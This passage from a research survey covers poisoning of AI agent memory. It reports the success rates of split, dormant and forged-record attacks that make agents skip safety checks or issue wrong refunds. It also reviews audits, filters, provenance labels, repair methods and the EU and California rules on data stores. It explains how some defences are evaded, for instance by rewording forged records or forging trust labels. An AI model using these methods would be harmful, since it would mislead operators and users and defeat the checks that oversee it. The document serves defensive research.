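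Sunil and colleagues expect attacks on a hospital's system to be very hard because it would hold millions of records. This is true for patients whom staff often ask about, but an attacker can still choose a patient or subject with few genuine entries, just as false web pages rank more easily on topics with few reliable ones.

### Entries that look harmless when saved

A false entry can also arrive in parts, or lie dormant until a particular situation occurs. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, compared these forms in 1,227 cases on ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. Each case ran once without the planted entry and once with it. Without it, the models gave the expected response 94.4% of the time. With it, and with no defence in place, they gave the attacker's response in 62.6% of cases:

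| Form of the attack | Share of cases with the attacker's response |
|---|---|
| One openly false entry | 45.4% |
| Several entries that are harmful only together | 51.7% |
| One entry that takes effect only in a certain situation | 76.7% |

These are end-to-end rates, so they already include the cases in which the agent failed to store or retrieve the entry. Entries that arrived through tool results or from other agents did more harm than entries from users. Memory systems that store text in intact blocks were more vulnerable than those that split it into separate facts.

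To find out whether an entry caused a response, Gao and colleagues removed it from the retrieved set and ran the request again. For split attacks they measured the interaction between two entries,

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ,

where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the effects of removing each entry alone and Δᵢⱼ is the effect of removing both. For the two halves of the refund rule, removing either half stops the refund, so Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For two copies of the whole rule, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Entries that act independently give 0. The average for split attacks was 0.176, measured on a graded score of how closely the response matched the attacker's goal. Removing all the planted parts turned 88.9% of the poisoned responses back into clean ones.

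When the system in the same tests checked entries before storing them, it blocked 40.2% of the openly false ones. Split attacks failed most often at retrieval. In 38.6% of cases, the parts got into memory but the search did not return all of them together. When the search did return them all, they produced the response the attacker wanted 83.6% of the time. Dormant entries produced it in 47.2% of all cases despite the checks, because nothing about them was harmful when they were written.

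### Forged records of the agent's own work

Agents also record what they have already done, such as checking a file. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FARMA that forges these records. The first forged entries recorded a safety check as already completed by an earlier step, and further entries cited them as precedent. In the shop, a forged record might show that staff had already confirmed a customer's identity.

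The attack assumes that the attacker can write to the memory, for example through a compromised plugin. The experiment therefore does not measure the writing stage, only whether the agent skips a check once the records are there. A trial counted as a success if the agent performed the check with an empty memory and skipped it with the forged records. Each result comes from 50 trials:

| Task | Model | Check skipped |
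|---|---|---|
| Importing medical records | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 100% for each |
| Answering questions | GPT-4o-mini | 52% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 48% |

The comparison isolates the effect of the forged records well, but the conditions favoured those records. The medical agent chose between importing with and without a check, and nothing else in its context was relevant to that choice. The other two agents also saw search results or product listings, which probably explains their lower rates. The test also used an empty memory, which is a poor model of a busy agent. Genuine records of failed checks might have weakened the effect of the forged ones, as legitimate entries did in the experiment by Sunil and colleagues.

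Rahman and Kim (2026) repeated the attack in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* and measured success rates of 98% to 100% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but 44% for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable because they follow the forged claims more faithfully, but one small model is weak evidence for this. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the same Llama model gave the attacker's response slightly more often than GPT-4o did (61.4% vs. 54.7%).

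### Companies that plant recommendations

The best-documented attempts outside laboratories come from marketing. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. This is the explicit-instruction channel, but the instruction arrives as the user's own message, so an assistant that follows instructions from its user but not from web pages would accept it.

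Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Free tools let any website add such a button. The count may miss many others, because the buttons are mostly on web pages and Microsoft looked at links in emails.

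Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry or how many answers changed. The report illustrates the writing stage with a walk-through in which an invented website appears among an assistant's saved memories. Its story of a finance chief who picks a supplier because of a planted memory is hypothetical. Microsoft also notes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours reported earlier.

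The laboratory results make it plausible that planted entries affect recommendations. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant, and entries about preferences often influenced related conversations. But their prompts had been refined over many rounds, and the companies' prompts are much simpler. Measuring the effect in a real assistant would require asking it for a recommendation repeatedly, with and without the entry.

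## How can a faulty memory be found, removed and kept out?

An operator usually learns of a faulty memory only after the agent has acted on it, for example by issuing a wrong refund. The operator then has to find the cause from a log and perhaps thousands of stored entries that nobody has read. As with a retrieval index, the natural test is to remove an entry and rerun the task. But the agent may already have copied the fault into other entries, and it will keep writing new entries after the repair.

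### Replaying the harmful action

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a harmful event, which consists of a request *q*, the harmful output *y* and the entries the agent retrieved. A function *h* is 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if not. For each retrieved entry *m*, the auditor removes *m* from the memory, repeats the search and the task, and notes how far the harm falls:

replay(*m*) = *h*(*q*, *y*) − *h*(*q*, *y* without *m*).

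This is the counterfactual effect, with harm as the output feature measured. If there are several harmful events, the auditor adds up each entry's scores across them and deletes nothing until every event has been scored, because an early deletion would change the later scores.

A second measure covers the whole memory. A small language model judges whether pairs of entries contradict each other, and each entry *m* receives the sum

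contradiction(*m*) = Σ *w*(*m*, *n*) · sim(*m*, *n*)

over its neighbours *n*, where *w* is the strength of the contradiction and sim the similarity of the two texts. The sum is large for an entry that disagrees with many others on its own subject. After bringing both measures to the same scale, the auditor combines them,

total(*m*) = 0.6 · replay(*m*) + 0.4 · contradiction(*m*),

then ranks the entries, removes those at the top and runs the original tasks again.

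The tests used MINJA, the attack that poisons a shared memory through ordinary questions. Planted records made one agent give wrong answers to questions containing the word "food", and made a shopping agent buy a particular product for customers who wanted a toothbrush. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after the clean-up. Every method removed the same number of entries.

| Task and model | Before | Random entries removed | Most often retrieved removed | Most at odds with neighbours removed | MemAudit |
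|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% | 0.0% |

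Either measure alone left the attack succeeding in 28% to 50% of cases, so the combination matters. The results also depend heavily on the weight of 0.6. For GPT-4o on questions, attacks succeeded 34% of the time at a weight of 0.4, never at 0.6 and 29% of the time at 0.8. The best weight for these two tests may therefore not suit another memory. For DeepSeek on questions, the paper gives conflicting figures of 10% and 0% at the same share of poison. The models date from 2024. The tests counted only attacked requests, so the harm to ordinary work from lost entries is unknown.

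Replay is also a lot of work for the operator. If the log doesn't contain the request and the retrieved entries, the operator has to reconstruct the search. The operator also has to simulate the task, and should replay it several times per entry because results can vary by chance.

### Two entries that support the same refund

Suppose the shop assistant's memory holds five notes on refunds. Two wrongly give the period as 90 days, and three correctly give it as 30. The search returns all five, and the assistant grants a refund on day 60 whenever its context includes a 90-day note. Removing either false note leaves the other, so the assistant still grants the refund, and both false notes have a replay score of zero, the same as the correct notes.

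The contradiction score separates them. If notes that disagree have *w* = 1 and a similarity of 0.8, each false note contradicts three others and scores 2.4, while each correct note contradicts two and scores 1.6. The auditor removes the two highest-ranked notes, and the refund stops. With three false notes and two correct ones, the scores change places:

| | Replay score | Contradiction score, two false notes | Contradiction score, three false notes |
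|---|---|---|---|
| Each 90-day note | 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Each 30-day note | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The auditor would now delete the correct notes.

Tan and colleagues found a similar reversal. In question answering, MemAudit worked when poisoned entries made up 20% of the memory, but at 25% the attacks still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the clean-up. In the shopping task, it worked at 15%, but at 24% the attacks succeeded as often as before the clean-up or slightly more often. They explain that planted entries begin to support one another, so removing one changes little and none stands out.

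Removing notes in groups can work whether or not the false notes are in the majority. In the example with two false notes, removing the two false notes together stops the refund, and none of the other nine possible pairs does. With three false notes, one of the ten triples does. Testing every individual note, pair and triple takes 25 replays for five notes and 1,350 for twenty. The contradiction score can help the operator choose which groups to try first. If the retest shows that the refunds continue, the operator can return to a snapshot from before the first planted entry, but this loses the legitimate work saved since then.

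### What survives a deletion

By the time someone deletes the 90-day note, the assistant may have approved a refund and saved it as a precedent, mentioned the rule in a weekly summary, and learned a procedure for paying late refunds without asking. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), traces of a single entry can remain in places such as conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons and shared stores.

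*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems by deleting or correcting source entries in two collections of agent records, or by changing the interface of a tool the entries described. After the systems applied their own updates, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent, and at least 92% of the agent's later actions used information that was no longer valid.

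Asking an agent to clean up its own memory works only some of the time. *MemSecBench* tested this in 24 combinations of agent platform, memory program and model, using a general request that did not name the planted entry. On average, the agents removed the false content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, kept all the genuine entries they needed in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. An operator who checks only that the false entry is gone would therefore miss the loss of genuine ones. Results varied widely between combinations. With GPT-5.5 and a memory program called A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93% of cases on OpenClaw but only 24% on Hermes.

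Little other evidence exists on repairing derived entries. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found that most concentrate on admitting, retrieving and containing entries. Few test whether a fault returns once the agent resumes learning.

### The record a full repair needs

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* that deleting a faulty memory does not by itself undo its effects. Once someone has identified the faulty entry, their method uses the agent's records to trace everything that used it, directly or through other steps. The method deletes the faulty entry and blocks access to entries derived from it, but keeps any conclusion that an unaffected source also supports. It then reruns only the steps that the corrected answer depends on.

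This requires the agent's software to record links as it works:

- for each entry, the messages, documents, tool results and earlier entries it came from, and the step that wrote it
- for each update, the entries it replaced, merged or deleted
- for each conclusion, tool call and answer, the entries and results it relied on

The order of events alone does not show which work a false note affected, because an agent may do unrelated work after reading it. Wang and colleagues do not try to reconstruct missing links from ordinary text logs.

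In 150 test cases from shopping, travel and customer support, the method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, was correct 77.3% of the time and made many more model calls. But the fault came back in 26.6% of cases with the method and in 12.1% with the alternative. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the method rerunning less of the work. Its rules may also contribute, because it blocks access to a derived entry only if the entry contains a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number or a date. A note that "late refunds are usually fine" has no such detail and would stay. No version of the method can recover money the agent has already paid, which needs a separate correction in the payment system.

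Zhao and colleagues take everything derived from a faulty source out of use first, then rebuild what they can and test each rebuilt item before the agent may use it. With complete records, no affected item stays in use, by design. They also deleted some of the links at random to see how much a gap matters. The results are close to what one would get if each affected item depended on the faulty source through a chain of 19 links, any one of which could break:

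share missed = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁹,

where *p* is the share of links missing.

| Links missing | Affected items still in use | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The length of 19 is a value that fits the measurements, and real records branch. Still, a log that captures 99% of the links can miss more than a sixth of what the operator needs to remove.

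The system does not restore most of the items it withdraws after a deletion, and many of them could not exist without the deleted source. It rebuilt 22.4% of the items it classed as repairable in one collection and 5.1% in the other. Trying every possible repair raised these rates only to 24.6% and 5.5%.

A learned skill can also be stored in weights, for example in a LoRA adapter trained on the agent's records. Withdrawing stored items is then not enough. In one test, withdrawal alone suppressed 12.5% of the material the adapter should have forgotten, hardly more than the 8.7% without any repair. Adding a round of unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress particular knowledge, raised this to 86.4%. Retraining the adapter from scratch reached 91.8% but took over eight times as much computing as unlearning.

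### Drafts and checks before saving

It is better to stop a bad entry before the agent uses it, because repair is so incomplete. One way is to save new entries as drafts. The agent may keep a draft for the current task but cannot rely on it in later tasks until a person or an official record confirms it. Nowaczyk likewise recommends keeping temporary working notes apart from lasting knowledge, but offers this as a design principle, without measurements. The best sign that strict confirmation helps comes from the health-records agent that Xiong and colleagues tested. It was right about three times as often when it saved only cases matching known answers as when it saved everything. But few operators have known answers to check against, and having staff confirm entries takes time and delays the benefit of what the agent has learned.

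Automatic checks are faster but easier to get past. Karamchandani and colleagues designed a write gate to block their own forged records. It lowered the attack's success on the medical agent from 100% to 0% and rejected none of 326 genuine records. All the protection in that test came from one of the gate's five layers, which scores a record's wording, structure and claims about past work. The researchers had based that layer's list of suspicious phrases on the attack's templates, and the layer gave little protection when an attacker who knew the patterns reworded the records.

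The security organisation OWASP offers a free tool for screening memory. In Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, its developer calls the current rules "a first layer" and says that tests against attackers who know them are still to come. The rules look for injected commands and leaked secrets, so they are not designed to catch a plausible but false refund period. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for memory operations, tested the tool's content detectors as a way to clean up false facts. They scored 0.036 on the paper's recovery measure, about as low as doing nothing.

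### Labels for where an entry came from

In the same benchmark, the record of each entry's source was the most useful tool for recovery. This is plausible because an entry's text often gives no sign that it is faulty. If an assistant summarises a courier's web page that contains the false refund rule, the summary is genuinely the assistant's own, even if it repeats the rule. *MemLineage* (2026) therefore attaches a signed trust label to each entry, along with a record of the entries it came from. A sensible rule is to trust a derived entry no more than its least trusted source. The summary would then keep the page's low trust, however often the assistant rewrote it.

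Labels fail if whoever writes the text can choose them. Karamchandani and colleagues labelled their forged records as the agent's own verified work, and the gate's source check let them through. The software that receives a text should set the label based on the channel the text arrived on. Even then, a label, like a publisher's signature, does not prove that the text is true. An agent that mainly reads outside documents will also collect mostly low-trust notes, many of them true and useful. Deshmukh and Das add in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks can show up in such metadata even when nothing in the text stands out, so labels can also help find groups of planted entries.

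### Limits on scope, lifetime and authority

Many harmful notes were once correct, but only for one customer or one week. *MemSecBench* illustrates this with a supplier's document that describes a payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent saves the account details but drops the date, and in July it pays an invoice into the wrong account. Storing the expiry date in a separate field that the search program checks would prevent this, even if a summary left the date out. A field for scope would keep the agent from applying the exception for one lost parcel to every customer.

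The evidence for such limits is indirect. In the experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant that kept only recent messages committed fewer violations than designs that searched the whole history, but it also lost access to potentially useful older information. Expiry can also remove a safeguard. An instruction never to call the production database directly should not lapse because nobody has repeated it, so prohibitions need different treatment from permissions.

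Operators can also limit what an entry may do. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store a text from its authority to influence an action. Under this principle, a note may record that a customer prefers email, but no note can authorise a payment. Separating facts from instructions is harder when one sentence contains both. In the *memorywire* tests, no automatic method removed an instruction embedded in a true and trusted fact without also destroying the fact, so the system sets such entries aside for a person to review.

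The separation would not catch the false refund rule either, since "refunds are available for 90 days" is worded as a fact. It would be safer for the payment program to look up the refund period in the shop's current policy and refuse any refund outside it. A false note could still lead to a wrong reply to the customer, but it could not cause a refund outside that period.

### Comparing memories with one another

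A-MemGuard (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks memory entries when the agent retrieves them. For each entry, the model separately works out what the entry implies for the current request. A program reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of linked concepts and drops entries whose chains differ too much from the rest. Comparing chains this way can expose an entry that looks harmless until a particular request arrives. A-MemGuard also saves the rejected chains as "lessons", and if the agent's final plan resembles one, the agent has to revise the plan. The method relies on agreement between entries, unlike the monitor that Al-Tawaha and colleagues built to predict violations from retrieved notes.

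The paper's headline result is that attack success fell by over 95%. For the health-records agent, this figure refers to how often planted records got past the check, which fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share of tasks in which the attack reached its goal fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. A year later, *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) retested A-MemGuard with newer models. In the table, "direct" attacks insert records into memory, and the others plant them through ordinary questions.

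| Agent and attack | Model | No defence | A-MemGuard | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, direct | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 36.2% | Wei and colleagues |
| Exam questions, through questions | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 25.6% | Wei and colleagues |
| Health records, direct | GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 65.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| Health records, direct | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 11.8% | Liu and colleagues |
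| General questions, direct | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 62.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| General questions, through questions | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.8% | 68.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| General questions, through questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 0.0% | Liu and colleagues |

A-MemGuard does offer protection, but it is uneven, and using a newer model does not make it dependable. Liu and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than its designers did.

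The effect on ordinary work also varies. In the original tests, accuracy on health records fell from 83.0% to 71.3% with GPT-4o-mini, while accuracy on general questions rose from 63.0% to 76.7%. Retrieving more entries improved the vote, but each extra entry gives the model more reasoning to do. In one setting, attacks succeeded 42% of the time with two entries and 4% with eight.

This vote needs several entries, most of them genuine. The version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* has to skip the check when there is only one entry, because there is nothing to compare it with. Forged records that cite one another can become the majority, and the attack by Karamchandani and colleagues on the medical agent, which used such records, still succeeded every time against A-MemGuard. A genuine entry can also be outvoted, as when the first note of a new refund period disagrees with all the old ones.

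Trust scoring is a milder approach that lowers the rank of a suspicious entry instead of dropping it. In DREAM, the method of Liu and colleagues, each entry *m* has a weight *t* between 0 and 1, and the search ranks entries for a request *q* by

score(*q*, *m*) = *t*(*m*) · cos(*q*, *m*).

Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding and measures how well the entry keeps its place. Each round lowers the weight of unusually unstable entries and restores weight to stable entries that have proved useful. The text stays in the store, so a wrong judgement can be reversed. In the health-records test with GPT-5.4-mini, 2.1% of direct attacks succeeded against DREAM, compared with 65.2% against A-MemGuard, and DREAM took less than half the time. For attacks on general questions made through the agent's own conversations, 12.0% succeeded against DREAM.

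DREAM's settings need care, because accuracy on general questions was 61.2% with the best settings but 32.4% when one of them was too high. The noise test also uses only embeddings and doesn't check what an entry means. A false refund rule written in ordinary words and saved among many genuine refund notes may therefore be as stable as its neighbours and keep its full weight.

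## How are these stores versioned, and what do laws and standards require?

An operator can reproduce a wrong refund only if the passages and notes the assistant read still exist as they were at the time. But staff edit help pages, agents rewrite their notes, and providers replace models. The operator therefore needs a saved version of each store and a log that links each output to the versions used. Some laws now require parts of this record, mostly for training data.

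### Hashes, manifests and snapshots

The basic tool is the content hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into a number of 256 bits, and changing "30 days" to "90 days" produces a completely different number. Two texts could in principle share a hash, but among *n* texts the chance of this is only about

*n*² / 2²⁵⁷,

or 4 × 10⁻⁵⁸ for ten billion documents. A hash therefore identifies one exact text. Even a stray space changes it, so the design that Patil proposed for government assistants strips invisible characters before hashing.

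A manifest lists the hash, source and date of every item in a store. Hashing the manifest gives a single number that identifies the whole store, because changing any item changes the manifest. For the roughly six billion documents behind Olmo 3 7B, the hashes alone would take about 190 gigabytes, less than one per cent of the space needed for the text. The manifest has to describe the documents after filtering and rewriting, since the model trained on those versions.

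A manifest can show that a document has changed, but the operator needs a snapshot to recover the old text. Suppose an index has 100,000 passages and 200 of them change every day. Saving a full copy each day would mean storing 36.5 million passages in a year. Storing each distinct passage once, plus a daily list of hashes, would reduce that to about 173,000 passages. Patil estimates that hashes, signatures and source records for 100,000 documents take up 37 megabytes, and that logging adds about one kilobyte per question. These figures come from a prototype, but they suggest that storage needs are small.

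Lineage is the part of provenance that records what each item was made from. For a passage, it records the version of the page and the program that cut the passage from it. For a note, it records the source message or tool result. If the shop withdraws a help page, it can use lineage to find every passage cut from that page and every note the agent wrote after reading it.

### One incident record

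Suppose the shop's assistant grants a refund on day 60. A complete record of the case would contain the following:

| Part of the record | In this case | What the shop loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request, instructions and settings | The customer's message, the shop's instructions and the degree of randomness | Any chance of asking the same question again |
| Model version | The provider's exact version number | The ability to tell a repaired fault from a changed model |
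| Corpus manifest | A list that only the model's developer has | Evidence on whether the model could have learned a 90-day rule in training |
| Index snapshot | The passages, their embeddings, the embedding model, the passage length and the search settings | The ability to remove a passage and search again |
| Memory snapshot | The agent's notes as they stood before the task | The ability to remove a note and replay the task |
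| Passages read | The 30-day policy, the page on exchanges and the page on return labels | The distinction between a search fault and an answer fault |
| Entries read | A note from August that late refunds are allowed | The actual cause |
| Tool calls and results | The order date and the payment | A realistic simulation of the rest of the task |

In this case the search worked, and the note caused the wrong refund. Without the list of entries the model read, an investigator would see a correct policy followed by a wrong refund and conclude that the model had ignored the retrieved passages. The shop might then switch to another model, which would read the same note.

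The shop needs the list of passages even if it has the index snapshot, because fast search programs usually approximate the nearest passages, so a rebuilt index can return slightly different ones. The model's reply can also vary with randomness switched off, because rounding on a shared server depends on the other requests the server is processing. A replay should therefore compare the share of replies that grant the refund, as with any counterfactual effect. The shop has to run the replay before the provider retires the model version.

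*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for assessing company agents, says an organisation should also be able to reconstruct who authorised an action, which policy applied and who approved an exception, and then replay the action under changed conditions. The paper argues for this without experiments. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions can omit how people delegated and supervised the work. In the shop, such a log would contain the August note but not what the supervisor meant when approving the refund for the lost parcel.

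### Versioned memory and the right to deletion

Several tools keep earlier versions of an agent's memory. OpenClaw stores its notes as text files, so an operator can track them with Git, the standard program for recording changes to code. Each Git version includes the hash of the previous one, so later tampering is visible. Mem0's documentation describes a function that returns the history of a single entry. Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep, records when a fact was true and when the system learned it, and marks a replaced fact as no longer valid instead of deleting it. This record would suit a refund period that changed on a known date.

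LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves a checkpoint after each step. A developer can rerun the task from a checkpoint or try a different continuation. Each checkpoint covers a single conversation, and LangGraph keeps long-term memory in a separate store. If the agent has rewritten a note in that store since the checkpoint, the rerun will read the new version. An operator who wants to reproduce how an agent handled an old refund needs both the checkpoint and a snapshot of the store from the same time.

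Keeping old versions conflicts with deleting personal data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as when the data is needed for legal claims. If a customer invokes this right, deleting the current note isn't enough when daily snapshots still contain the data. To remove it from Git, the operator has to rewrite the history, which changes the hash of every later version.

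Keeping only the hash of a deleted note may not make it anonymous. If the note was a phone number, someone who knows the format could hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers within seconds on a graphics card and look for a match. It is better to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy the key on request. The log can still show that an entry existed, when the agent read it and when the shop erased it, but nobody can replay that case in full. Another option is to delete all snapshots after a fixed period, which limits how far back an investigation can go.

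### The EU AI Act on high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest data rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring. A refund assistant normally isn't high-risk. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers' management of training, validation and testing data must cover where the data comes from, how they prepare it, what it is supposed to measure and any gaps or biases. The datasets must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".

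These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on sale by then are exempt as long as their design stays the same. The regulation's explanation of this exemption doesn't mention data stores, so it is unclear whether replacing an index could count as a design change.

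Article 15 addresses the attacks described in earlier sections more directly. It requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate the training data set, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Its general clauses can also cover retrieval indexes and memory, though it names neither. High-risk systems must withstand outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their outputs, which would include someone planting a note. According to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies within the system, and an outdated help page could be one of these.

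Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes them as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. An agent that saves a wrong refund as a precedent fits this description. But the clause covers only systems that "continue to learn" after release, and it is unclear whether this includes an agent whose notes change while its weights stay fixed. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system is deemed to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity rules if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

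High-risk systems will also have to keep automatic logs. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but does not specifically require them to record the passages or notes behind an answer. Only certain biometric systems have to log the reference database they searched. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce its output, which seems to include retrieved passages. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data to make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty could therefore cover an employer's index of hiring rules, although Article 10 does not mention such indexes.

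### Public summaries of training content

A separate rule requires providers of general-purpose models, whatever the models' final use, to publish a summary of the training content using the EU AI Office's template. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and will apply to older ones from 2 August 2027. The office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

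Under the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), the summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. Providers have to name large public datasets and the top 10% of web domains by amount of text collected. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000. Providers give the total size only in one of three broad ranges and don't have to report the exact mix of sources. A company that fine-tunes a model enough to become its provider reports only the data it added and names the original model, so readers can trace the model's lineage from one summary to the next. The template also has fields for a version number and links to earlier versions.

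Such a summary would rarely help to trace an output. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the planted comments were on other people's websites, so a list of domains would at most name sites that looked harmless. The AI Office checks whether the provider has filled in the form properly, but not whether the provider used a particular work.

Because the law refers to "training", the notice explicitly leaves retrieval out of the required sections unless the model learns from the retrieved data. A footnote says that retrieved data may significantly influence outputs and that providers may disclose it voluntarily.

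### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary of the datasets" used in development (quoted in Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The 12 required topics include sources or owners, approximate size, licences, personal information, cleaning, collection dates and synthetic data (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). Developers must also post a summary before releasing a substantial update, including retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes the system. The law covers releases since January 2022 and has no exemption for small developers.

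AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so it would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the new disclosure duty. The law covers data used to train a system, so a company that only adds documents to a retrieval index would probably have nothing to disclose.

### Voluntary standards and bills of materials

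Most of the more specific advice is voluntary. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting data used to train and operate AI systems. It recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes and signing datasets, and warns about web pages that change after a dataset lists them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common vocabulary and a taxonomy that includes poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection.

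The ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards covers data quality for analytics and machine learning, including quality measures and requirements for managing quality. OWASP's lists of security risks are the only documents here that include a risk for each store: "Data and Model Poisoning" for training data, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" for retrieval indexes and, in the list for agents, "Memory & Context Poisoning" for agent memory.

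A bill of materials lists a product's components. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats originally for software, can now describe datasets, including their origin, licence and hash. They can carry some of the information that *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed recording, such as how and why the data was collected. A bill of materials can also list a retrieval index if its operator publishes numbered versions. Agent memory is poorly suited to this because it can change after every task.

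| Instrument | What it covers | Binding in December 2026? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Training, validation and testing data | No, starts in December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems | The provider, national authorities and sometimes an outside assessor |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Training data by name, the other stores through general clauses | No, same dates | The same |
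| AI Act, public summary | Training data | Yes, for new general-purpose models | The AI Office |
| AB 2013 | Training data | Yes, in California | Probably the state's attorney general |
| GDPR | Personal data in any store | Yes | Data protection authorities |
| *AI Data Security* | Data for training and operation | No | Nobody |
| NIST's taxonomy | Attacks through training data or content the model reads | No | Nobody |
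| ISO/IEC 5259 | Data for analytics and machine learning | Only if a contract requires it | The customer or an auditor |
| OWASP's lists | All three stores | No | Nobody |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Datasets, and an index if the operator lists it | Only if a buyer or another rule requires it | Usually the buyer |

### Are indexes and memory less regulated?

The wording of the AI-specific laws suggests that they treat training data differently from the other stores. Training data has its own quality rules and disclosure duties, while neither the AI Act nor AB 2013 mentions a retrieval index or an agent's memory as such. The quality rules have not yet taken effect, so for now the difference is mainly in disclosure. None of the AI-specific rules in force requires the shop or its model provider to keep a false refund period out of any store.

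General laws apply whichever store the information is in. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so it covers a note that gives the wrong address for a customer, but not one that gives the wrong refund period. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal didn't need to establish whether the mistake came from the model or a document.

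Training data may deserve different treatment because one corpus can affect the users of every product built on the model, and those users can't inspect it. But the present rules require disclosures about training data that outsiders can hardly verify, and don't clearly require a log of retrieved passages, which would be easy to keep and test. For a system that makes important decisions, requiring such a log would probably do more to explain individual errors than requiring a longer training summary.

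### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of disclosure want to give outsiders information that only developers have. The European Commission's notice mentions copyright holders who want to enforce their rights, researchers who study a model's limits and companies that build on it. Jacqui Irwin, who sponsored AB 2013, argued that disclosure would let consumers compare systems, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), an account of its brief to the court, that transparency laws can weaken large companies' control over information about their systems.

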